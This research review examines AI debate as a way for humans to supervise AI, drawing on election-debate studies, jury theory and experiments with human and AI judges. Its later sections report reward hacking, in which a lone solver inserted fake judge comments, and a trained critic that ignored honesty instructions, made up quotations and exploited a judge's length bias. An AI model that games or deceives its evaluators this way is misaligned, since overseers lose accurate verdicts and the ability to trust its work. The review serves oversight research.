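In both groups, 33 percent said Ford had done the better job and 23 percent said Carter had. But only 27 percent of the first group thought the media had declared Ford the winner, compared with 45 percent of the second. The second group was more aware of the commentators' verdict but no more likely to agree with it.

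One reason may be that the coverage was mild. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *First Debate Image Analysis*, broadcast the next day, gave Ford only a slight edge, and more people remembered television reports of a draw than reports that Ford had done well. The commentators also had no striking new fact to offer, whereas after the second debate they could explain that Ford had been wrong about Eastern Europe.

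Two debates are too few to show that commentary persuades viewers when it gives facts but not when it only gives a verdict. Still, commentary can correct a mistake. After the second debate, voters who thought less of Ford's performance once they understood his error may well have judged it more accurately than they had the night before. Keeping commentary from the judge of an AI debate blocks such corrections as well as spin.

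### The same debate with different commentary

Experimenters can avoid the problem of changing samples by assigning commentary at random. In *Capturing the Power of a Campaign Event*, Fridkin, Kennedy and colleagues (2007) studied the final 2004 debate between George W. Bush and John Kerry using an experiment, an opinion survey, and a content analysis of the debate and the instant commentary.

One group in the experiment saw only the debate. A second also watched 20 minutes of commentary on NBC, and a third spent 20 minutes reading commentary on CNN's website. According to Sides, people who saw only the debate and people who read CNN tended to think Kerry had won, while those who watched NBC tended to think Bush had won.

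The NBC and CNN groups had watched the same debate, so the difference between them must have come from what followed it. The cause could have been the content of the commentary or the medium, since one group watched television and the other read.

Gross, Porter and Wood (2017), in *Presidential Debates in the Age of Partisan Media*, ran a larger test of this kind during the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Outside an experiment, Republicans are more likely to choose Fox News and Democrats to choose MSNBC, so a difference between the two audiences proves little. Porter explained the design in the Niskanen Center's *How Presidential Debates Influence Voters* (2019), a podcast episode. The researchers recruited people online about a week beforehand and paid them to follow one of five randomly assigned instructions:

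- watch the debate and 30 minutes of commentary on Fox News
- watch the debate and 30 minutes of commentary on MSNBC
- watch only the debate, on Fox News
- watch only the debate, on MSNBC
- watch only the debate, on C-SPAN, a channel that adds little of its own

To check whether people had done as asked, the researchers showed them photographs of television presenters. About 33 percent of those assigned the Fox commentary recognised that Megyn Kelly had been on air, compared with 13 percent of those told to switch off after the debate. Some in the second group evidently kept watching, which would make the measured effect of commentary slightly too small.

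The commentary changed opinions, but the channel that showed the debate made little difference. People who watched the MSNBC commentary rated Clinton more favourably on qualities such as her command of the issues, and people who watched the Fox commentary did the same for Trump. Most of the effect seems to have come from the Fox commentary, because MSNBC's viewers and people who had seen no commentary gave similar answers about who won. Part of the Fox programme was a friendly interview with Trump, so its viewers heard him continue the debate without an opponent.

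Gross and colleagues found no effect on how people intended to vote. This offers limited reassurance for AI debate, because a judge's verdict is much more like an answer to "Who won?" than like a vote.

The effects also lasted. KPBS (2016) reported early results showing that the gap between Republicans who had watched MSNBC's commentary and those who had watched Fox's had grown a week later. Nearly all Democrats thought Clinton had won, whichever channel they watched. In Ghana, by contrast, the effect of the debates themselves had disappeared in the full sample within two days. Verdicts on a debate may last longer because people keep hearing about the debate from others.

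Porter was unsure what "Who won?" measures, since some people may repeat what they have heard in the media. The researchers therefore also asked about specific qualities. Pollsters in 1976 had dealt with the same problem by asking separately who did better and who the media said had won.

### Reactions during the debate

Visible reactions contain less information than commentary, but they seem to influence viewers at least as much. Steven Fein, George Goethals and Matthew Kugler published four experiments on them in 2007. In the first two, people watched either an intact debate or a version without the candidates' one-liners or without the audience's response to them. In the third, a display showed the supposed reactions of fellow participants. In the fourth, people watched a live debate alongside actors who reacted on instruction. In all four experiments, the reactions produced large shifts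 in how people judged the candidates' performance.

Colin Davis, Jeffrey Bowers and Amina Memon tested a newer form of the same influence in 2011. Some broadcasters show a moving line, known as the worm, that tracks how a sample of undecided voters is responding. The researchers showed 150 people a live broadcast of a British election debate with a manipulated worm added. Most did not realise the worm had been manipulated, but it affected who they thought had won, who they preferred as prime minister and how they intended to vote.

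The effect on voting intentions contrasts with what Gross and colleagues found. But the British participants answered just after the debate, and the effect may not last. Viewers also had some reason to follow the worm, because if a hundred undecided voters dislike an answer, they may have noticed something wrong with it. Following others is reasonable when their reactions are genuine and independent, but the experiment shows that it can badly mislead viewers when the reactions are neither.

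### Where spin could enter an AI debate

Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all recorded judges' verdicts as soon as the debate ended, and Carro and colleagues added only discussion among judges. None of these teams gave judges commentary from outside the debate or questioned them again days later. It therefore remains unknown how easily a commentator could change a judge's verdict.

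Judges in real use may be less sheltered from spin. If debates are long, judges may want a summary, and an AI system will probably write it. That system would have much the same power over judges as NBC or CNN had over debate viewers in 2004. Designers could let both debaters object to omissions in the summary, just as they could let them object to the judge's instructions.

An AI judge might also defer to a summary, as some judges deferred to the critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

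Published verdicts would help judges decide similar cases consistently, but they would also influence judges the way applause does. A judge who knows that nine others chose an answer has a reason to choose it too, so the tenth verdict adds little independent evidence.

Appeals would allow corrections like the one journalists made in 1976. But a second judge who knows who won the first time would start with a prior belief. Designers could pass on any new evidence, let the opponent answer it, and withhold the first verdict. The second judge would then get the useful part of commentary without being told what to conclude.

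A debater can also put spin in the transcript itself. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model that presented its solution with no opponent to reply learned from the rewards alone to add fake audience reactions, such as "The judge is convinced".

Researchers could measure these influences cheaply. After a judge gives a verdict, the researchers could reveal an invented majority verdict from earlier judges, correct half the time, and let the judge answer again. They could then measure the harm a wrong majority does by comparing how often these judges abandon right answers with how often judges in a control group do so without seeing another verdict.

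### Human judges who vote or talk

Discussion among judges is the only form of outside influence tested in an AI debate experiment. Carro and colleagues compared it with voting, using the same scientific topics as in their single-judge experiment.

The researchers formed 72 groups of three after the fact from participants in three of their experiments, grouping people who had read the same debate. They counted the answers each person had already given alone rather than holding separate votes. In a confidence-weighted vote, each answer counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence. If two judges choose one answer with confidences of 40 and 45 and the third chooses the other with 90, the third judge's answer wins by 90 to 85.

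After reading a debate and answering alone, 127 people discussed it in online chat rooms of two to four judges. A researcher welcomed each group, encouraged everyone to take part and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. In another version, each of 105 people talked with two AI judges that argued for opposite answers.

| Method | Unit | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
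|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| Discussion among people | 127 judges | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI judges | 105 judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both kinds of vote produced a gain of 19 points, which was significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). Discussion produced no clear gain beyond that of the debate. When human judges talked with each other, six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. When they talked with AI judges, nine switched to the right answer and six switched away from it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

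Discussion raised people's average confidence from 66 to 71 when they talked with each other and from 71 to 76 when they talked with AI judges. Hearing other judges agree seems to have reassured them without making them more accurate. If designers use confidence to decide which verdicts to trust, they should record it before judges talk.

The results are weaker evidence for voting over discussion than the gains suggest. After voting, 62.5 percent of groups were right, and after discussion among people, 62.2 percent of individuals were right. Voting shows a larger gain mainly because it started lower. Weighting by confidence got only two more groups right out of 72.

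Voting still has a practical advantage, because the judges don't have to meet and researchers can combine answers given on different days. But it requires three judges per debate instead of one.

### Why independent votes can help

Suppose that three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

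This is the simplest case of the Condorcet jury theorem. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Each judge is right | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 71% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 29% |

Independent errors partly cancel out when judges are right more often than not. When they are usually wrong, adding judges makes the majority worse.

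The formula also accounts for most of the improvement that Carro and colleagues found for voting. When *p* is near 50 percent, each extra point of individual accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the accuracy of a majority of three. The 216 people in the 72 groups improved by 13 points as individuals, so the formula predicts a gain of about 19.5 points for the groups, almost exactly what they gained. Voting therefore magnified the judges' individual improvement, and it would have magnified a decline in the same way.

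Discussion can undo the benefit by making the judges' errors depend on each other. If three judges would each be right 60 percent of the time on their own, but two of them always adopt the first speaker's answer, the group is also right 60 percent of the time, no better than a single judge. The experiments on applause and the worm suggest that people start following others' opinions even when they have very little information about them.

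Discussion should help most when the judges know different things. For example, one judge may notice that a quotation was cut off too early and tell the others. Navajas and colleagues (2018, cited by Carro and colleagues) found that one-minute discussions in small groups improved collective answers. But judges of an AI debate have all read the same transcript, so they may have less to tell each other than people who know different things.

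Designers can combine the two methods by collecting independent verdicts first and letting judges talk only when they disagree. If they keep the verdicts from before and after the discussion, they can check whether talking helps.

### Errors that judges share

Neither voting nor discussion protects against a mistake that most of the judges make. If one debate in five contains a false argument that fools everyone, no panel, however large, can be right more than 80 percent of the time.

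In half of the 72 human groups, most members began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After the debate, these groups chose the right answer in 41.7 percent of majority votes, compared with 83.3 percent for groups in which most members began with the right belief. Debate had improved the results of both kinds of group, but those that mostly began with the misconception still voted for a wrong answer more often than the right one.

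Identical AI judges are even more likely to share errors. Carro and colleagues built panels from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned each copy a belief, as they had with single AI judges, so that the panels always split 2–1 or 4–3. In three-judge panels that voted, the group's answer mostly followed the majority's assigned belief. After the debate, these panels were correct 95.5 percent of the time when the majority had been assigned the right belief, and 12.1 percent when it had been assigned the wrong one. Larger panels did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

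When the copies talked to each other, they tended to conform. In panels of three, 25 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8 percent of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54 percent of minority judges and 5 percent of majority judges changed their answer.

Conformity can help, because a judge who joins a correct majority ends up with the right answer. But minority judges whom the researchers had given the right belief abandoned the correct answer 26 percent of the time, while minority judges with the wrong belief adopted it only 18 percent of the time. In panels of three, that difference could be due to chance. It counts against the hope that a single judge who sees the truth will persuade the others.

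Forcing panels to agree also lowered their accuracy, from 49 to 44 percent. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels deadlocked, and 24 went from a correct majority to an incorrect result. Deadlocks may therefore account for as many as two thirds of those 24, and a designer could send deadlocked cases to another panel.

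Discussion worked better when the judges differed. It raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five AI models, with different demographic descriptions in their instructions. In panels of seven identical judges, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, which could be chance. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the different models from that of the descriptions, and it did not test voting in diverse panels.

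Different models can still make the same errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers to questions were correct, without an AI debate beforehand. The best jury of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Groups of models that discussed their judgements were never more accurate than their strongest member working alone.

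A debater trained to win could learn to exploit these shared mistakes, a problem known as judge hacking. Voudouris, Witte and Akata, whose work prompted the experiments with panels, argue that diverse juries could make this harder. An argument that exploits a weakness in one model may fail on another. But if all the models share the weakness, every judge on the panel will reward the same false argument.

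Unanimity would then be a poor sign of accuracy. Dewan makes a related argument about courts and committees in *When Consensus Acquits*. If somebody can force a panel to agree, consensus suggests that the panel has been captured, and the best defence may be a rule against convicting by consensus. Designers of AI debates could not simply reject unanimous verdicts, because independent judges will also agree when a question is easy. They could instead give panels some debates with known answers in which the dishonest side is unusually persuasive, and measure how often the whole panel is wrong.

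## Errors caused by style and speaking order, and what training does with them

In 2003 the political scientist James Druckman published *The Power of Television Images*, an experiment on the first debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon in 1960. He randomly assigned people to watch the debate or listen to only the audio. Viewers were more likely than listeners to think Kennedy had won. They also relied more on their impressions of the candidates' personalities and learned more from the debate.

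Druckman's participants did not choose whether to watch the debate or only listen to it. Both groups heard the same words in the same voices, so only the pictures can explain the difference between them. The popular story that radio listeners in 1960 thought Nixon had won, while television viewers preferred Kennedy, proves little because those people chose how to follow the debate, and the radio audience may already have leaned towards Nixon.

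The judge of an AI debate usually reads a transcript, which removes the effect of the pictures and any effect of the voices, which Druckman could not measure because everyone heard them. It also removes whatever helped viewers learn more than listeners. But one debater may still write at greater length or sound more expert, and one usually speaks first. If style or speaking order wins debates regardless of who is right, training will reward it.

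### Rhetoric in detective-story debates

Liu and colleagues measured how much an argument's style can sway human judges. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In one of them, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. One debater correctly accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in thick carpet, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose coat has very large pockets. The judges never saw the story. They read a six-turn debate in which each side described the events, made its accusation and replied to the other.

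The researchers produced 68 debates, consisting of one plain version for each story and 64 versions in which one side used a particular kind of rhetoric. There were four kinds, each aimed at a known bias:

- **Anchoring** is giving too much weight to the information one receives first.
- **Verbosity bias** is preferring the longer argument.
- **Pro-jargon bias** is taking technical language as a sign of expertise.
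- **Fallacy oversight** is accepting flawed reasoning as valid.

The side with the rhetoric accused the real culprit in half of these 64 debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

Each of the 369 judges decided one debate. They chose the first speaker 66.9 percent of the time when that speaker used the rhetoric, and 49.7 percent of the time when the second speaker did. The average shift toward the side using the rhetoric was half this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002).

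The estimates for the four kinds range from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None is statistically significant alone, since only about 75 judges saw each kind, and nothing suggests that they differ from one another. The verbosity estimate is also hard to interpret because the longer arguments contained an extra relevant reason, and some judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length.

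The rhetoric did not change the judges' average accuracy, because it helped the right side as often as the wrong one. Judges were right slightly more than 51 percent of the time with or without it. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would have missed the effect.

That accuracy is hardly better than a coin toss, and far below the 84 to 88 percent that human judges reached in the best debates about science-fiction stories. The rules may explain part of the gap, because these judges had no marked quotations to rely on and the debaters could not introduce new evidence in their replies, so an honest debater could not add a fact it had left out. The researchers also made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious.

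The way Liu and colleagues screened the debates makes it difficult to say how large the effect would be elsewhere. They tested each version on six AI models and kept it only if the rhetoric changed at least one model's verdict in its favour and changed none the other way. If a version failed, they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. Ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect, but a debater in training goes through far more thorough selection than this screening.

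Second, the opponent's turns were the same in the plain and manipulated versions, so the opponent never responded to the rhetoric. In a live debate, the opponent could tell the judge that a technical term adds nothing or that a conclusion does not follow. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main protections debate is supposed to provide.

### Noticing rhetoric and resisting it

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about biased arguing. Among those who had read a debate with rhetoric, 55 percent said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49 percent of those who had read a plain debate. Only 30 percent correctly named the side that had used it, and only 11 percent correctly named the kind.

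Judges who correctly named the side using rhetoric had ruled for that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Noticing rhetoric may help people discount it. But judges answered the question about rhetoric after giving their verdict, so some may just have described the side they had rejected as biased. Either way, the judges who named the right side were no more accurate about the culprit than those who had noticed nothing.

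Judges who knew the relevant bias well followed it as often as those who did not. Judges who said they were very familiar with detective puzzles were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those with little familiarity, although the difference is barely statistically significant.

The most confident judges were right less than half the time, but in the debates on unfamiliar science, confident verdicts were right more often than the others. Designers who plan to train only on confident verdicts would therefore have to check that confidence predicts accuracy on the kind of question they are asking.

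Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric and style for only two of the mistaken verdicts in debates between people, or about 8 percent. Style may have mattered less because their judges could question the debaters and read marked quotations. However, a researcher reviewing a transcript can blame style only where its influence is visible. Liu and colleagues compared groups who read different versions and found an influence that most of their judges had not noticed.

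### First and last words

Speaking order made an even larger difference in the detective debates. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second (*p* < 0.001). In the plain debates, the figures were 75 and 32 percent.

Liu and colleagues consider this a true effect of order, because the culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But each story used only one order, so comparing the orders also means comparing different stories, which varied in difficulty.

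| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Judges who were right | Readers of the full story who called the culprit guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 82% |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 58% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 88% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 66% |

The third column covers the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last column uses votes from the website that published the stories and includes only readers who voted on the culprit.

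If order made no difference, the two stories that judges found easiest would still both land in the "first" group one time in six, which is far too often to rule out chance, whatever the *p*-value for individual judges. The website votes make an order effect more plausible, since readers of the full stories did not find the first two culprits easier to identify than the last two. But a clue that is obvious in a story may be weak in a debate about it. To settle this, researchers would have to show the same debate to some judges in one order and to other judges in the reverse order.

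With AI judges, the advantage may go to the second speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions. In one version, the debaters took turns, so the second speaker could respond to the first and had the last word. An older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged all the debates.

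Each pair of models held 290 debates. Without bias, the second speaker should have won about 145 of them, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won more often than chance can easily explain. The debate questions had no correct answers, so the researchers could not tell whether the bias made the judge less accurate.

This result is also confounded, because the second speaker may have won partly by defending the side the judge already preferred. Before each debate, the first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with its views, and models often switched to the side this imaginary judge would like. That probably left the second speaker with the side that models tend to favour. The real judge had no such personality, and in debates with alternating turns it picked the same side of a question about 86 percent of the time,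 across different debaters.

The two experiments found opposite results, and neither isolates the effect of order. People and AI models may well respond to order differently. A person who reads quickly may interpret the whole case in light of the first account, whereas an AI judge may give more weight to an argument that nobody answered. These explanations are guesses until someone varies only the order.

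Designers can deal with order more easily than with rhetoric. They can have the debaters write at the same time, as Khan and colleagues did. One argument still has to appear above the other on the page, so Carro and colleagues had the judge read each simultaneous debate twice, with the arguments swapped the second time. Designers could discard any verdict that changes with the swap. If debaters must take turns, a random order at least stops the bias from favouring one side on average. An honest debater who wins 63 percent of debates when speaking first and 41 percent when speaking second wins 52 percent overall.

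Designers cannot randomise the speaking order when one debater criticises the other's work, because the critic has to speak second. They can let the first debater reply, but then that debater has the last word.

In the same experiment, models won more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand, which fits the premise that lies are harder to defend. But a separate AI model that graded individual arguments rated those that went against the debater's own views as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Scoring arguments for these qualities would therefore have favoured positions the debaters had rejected.

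### Why a small bias matters more in training

A style that gains a candidate a few points affects one election, and candidates' styles change little from one debate to the next. But an AI debater in training receives a very large number of verdicts, and training makes whatever won more likely the next time. The judge's random errors mostly cancel out over that many verdicts, but a preference for long arguments does not, because it pushes the debaters toward longer arguments every time.

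Suppose that a debater receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and that an honest debater facing a liar wins with probability *p*. The average reward for honesty is then

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the debater defending the true answer wins 58 percent of debates, that debater averages 0.16 and its opponent averages −0.16. A debater that can choose which answer to defend should therefore learn to defend the true one. A 58 percent win rate is realistic for a hard subject, as 57.6 percent of human judges were right after the debates on unfamiliar science.

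Now suppose that the liar discovers a kind of rhetoric worth 8.6 points and the honest debater does not. The truth then wins 49.4 percent of debates, and the average reward for honesty is

2 × 0.494 − 1 ≈ −0.01

The reward has changed sign, so training now slightly favours lying, even though the judge still gets nearly half of the verdicts right. The result depends on who uses the rhetoric:

| Who uses the rhetoric | Truth wins | Average reward for honesty |
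|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Only the liar | 49.4% | −0.01 |
| Only the honest debater | 66.6% | 0.33 |
| Both, if the effects cancel | 58.0% | 0.16 |

Each debater gains 8.6 points by using the rhetoric, whatever the other does, so training will probably teach both to use it. If it works equally well for both sides, the bottom row is the most likely outcome.

The effects of rhetoric may not cancel when both sides use it. Liu and colleagues could not test this, because none of the 68 detective debates had rhetoric on both sides. Two padded arguments may hide the decisive fact better than one, which would reduce the original 58 percent. And an honest debater gains little from some techniques, such as inventing a flaw in the opponent's argument when there are real ones to point out.

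The example also depends on how close 58 percent is to 50. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, rhetoric multiplies a side's odds of winning by 1.44. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right 88 percent of the time, or odds of about 7.3 to 1. If only the liar used the rhetoric, those odds would fall to 5.1 to 1, and the honest side would still win 84 percent of debates and earn 0.67 on average.

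Marked quotations and other measures that make judges more accurate therefore make biases of this size easier to tolerate. But if debaters come upon a technique worth more than 8.6 points during training, training will reinforce it.

### Judge hacking

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, Voudouris (2026) argued that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. When debaters learn such techniques in training, the result is judge hacking. Diverse juries might make this harder.

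Suppose one judge makes mistakes at random in 20 percent of debates, and another makes mistakes only in the 20 percent that involve statistics. Both are right 80 percent of the time. A debater can't make the first judge's mistakes more likely, but it can make the second's more likely by bringing statistics into every debate. The second judge's accuracy will then be much lower than the 80 percent measured before training.

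For this reason, an experiment with untrained debaters can only show how accurate judges are before anyone has searched for their weaknesses. A training run is needed to find out whether opponents get better at exposing tricks as fast as debaters find new ones.

### Training debaters against an AI judge

In their 2024 self-play study, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions about stories that an AI judge could not see. The judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. When they instead trained a single consultant to persuade the judge, accuracy did not improve. This was early evidence that training need not reward deception, but the study's conditions favoured debate, because the text was hidden from the judge and quotations were marked.

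Kenton and colleagues published a harder test in August 2026, in which Alice solved competition-style mathematics problems and Bob criticised her solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged them and could see everything except their private reasoning. The judge stayed the same while Alice and Bob kept learning. The researchers compared this with a baseline in which Alice faced the judge alone, and used the answer key only to measure the results.

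In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy began to fall. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn more reward without doing the task better. To follow it, the researchers measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

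*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge who guesses.

Training can increase rewards while making the judge less accurate. In an invented example, Alice gets 75 of every 100 solutions right throughout training. Early on, the judge accepts 70 of the right solutions and 5 of the 25 wrong ones, for a coefficient of 0.73. Later, it accepts 74 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The share of solutions that earn a reward has risen from 75 to 94 percent, but the coefficient has dropped to 0.34.

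The coefficient fell steadily when Alice had no opponent, and stayed stable for much longer when she had one. Debate also led to slightly higher accuracy on problems outside the training set:

| What supplied the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, with Alice alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Alice and Bob | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on the answer key. The gain was small, at two points, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to accuracy staying near its peak. Without an opponent, accuracy fell after its peak, and on questions without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training to avoid that drop.

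The judge's behaviour helps explain the difference. When Alice worked alone, she was adding fake comments by the judge or Bob to about 90 percent of her solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete, and to almost all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debates, the judge continued to work through the solution step by step. Alice did not develop these habits there, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

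The benefit of debate apparently came from an opponent who gained by exposing Alice and kept improving. When Kenton and colleagues instead had the judge pick the better of two solutions by Alice, she learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline. Debates with a critic that did not learn alongside her did no better than the baseline.

### Critics who exploit the judge

The opponent can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem. The judge was favouring length, the bias that Liu and colleagues estimated to be largest in people. A penalty for exceeding a limit of between 50 and 150 words fixed this, but it also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions.

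Training overrode instructions to be honest. In one version, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws. In another, they told him to make the strongest case against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way in both. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, which occasionally won him some of the judge's votes.

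Bob behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to 50 words. He often made up quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Marked quotations would stop the first tactic, but the researchers instead gave Alice an extra turn to reply. Her accuracy then nearly matched her accuracy under the stronger judge without that turn, although her replies also became more aggressive.

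Rebuttals made little difference to AI judges in experiments without training, but the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* cautions against concluding that they are useless in training. The result with the weaker judge supports this caution, since a reply matters little when the critic is mostly honest but much more once the critic has learned to bluff. With the stronger judge, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from the extra turn.

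They also tested whether Bob could learn to be useful when rewarded only for honesty. In one test, he acted as the judge and received a reward for correctly classifying Alice's solutions, which he learned to do well. In another, he received a reward for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side it favoured, and he improved only slowly. Bob could evidently learn to recognise the right verdict, but the judge was hard to persuade, and better debaters alone cannot solve that problem.

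Training has not always contained reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also used mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. Alice's counterpart became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues point out that those problems were easier and that the starting model could already solve most of them, so it had less left to learn besides persuasion. This may explain the different results, but the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the models and the training method.

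The forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* raises doubts about how debate helps. It describes experiments in which the debating agents got progressively better at swaying a judge that did not learn. Accuracy fell in consultancy and stayed level in debate, much as in the mathematics experiment. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the judge's verdicts on several random selections from the image. The post concludes that the opponent mostly restrained reward hacking and did not help the judge reach answers beyond its own ability. When the judges were trained too, debate did about as well as consultancy.

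If this holds more generally, debate could keep training from going wrong without letting a limited judge settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone, which is the larger benefit in the original theory. But images are a very different task from mathematics, and the accuracy of the mathematics debates also stopped improving before reaching the level of training on the answer key.

### What AI judges leave unknown about people

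All of these training runs used AI judges. They show that an opponent can slow down reward hacking when the judge is a particular language model, but not that the same would happen with human judges. A person would probably not mistake a comment written in the judge's voice for their own opinion. But people get tired, skip long passages and may care about the answer, and a debater could learn to exploit all of that.

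The tasks also differ from those that matter most. A mathematics problem has one final answer, which a determined judge can often work out. Kenton and colleagues note that success is harder to define for much of what people want from AI. A programming assistant, for example, should write code that other people can maintain as well as code that passes its tests. When there is no single answer to check, a judge may rely more on style.

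If designers train a model to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, debaters could exploit both the human errors it learned to reproduce and its own errors in predicting those verdicts. The detective debates provide some evidence that people and AI models make some of the same errors, since rhetoric that Liu and colleagues had selected for its effect on AI models also influenced people. But the experiments by Khan and colleagues suggest that the overlap is far from complete.

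Researchers could train debaters against an AI judge, with no people in the training loop, and then show human judges transcripts from the beginning, middle and end of training without telling them which stage each came from. If people's accuracy fell from the early transcripts to the late ones, the debaters would have learned tricks that work on people as well. The researchers would need to use the same questions at every stage, and randomise which side speaks first where the format allows, so that they do not mistake a difference in questions or speaking order for an effect of training.
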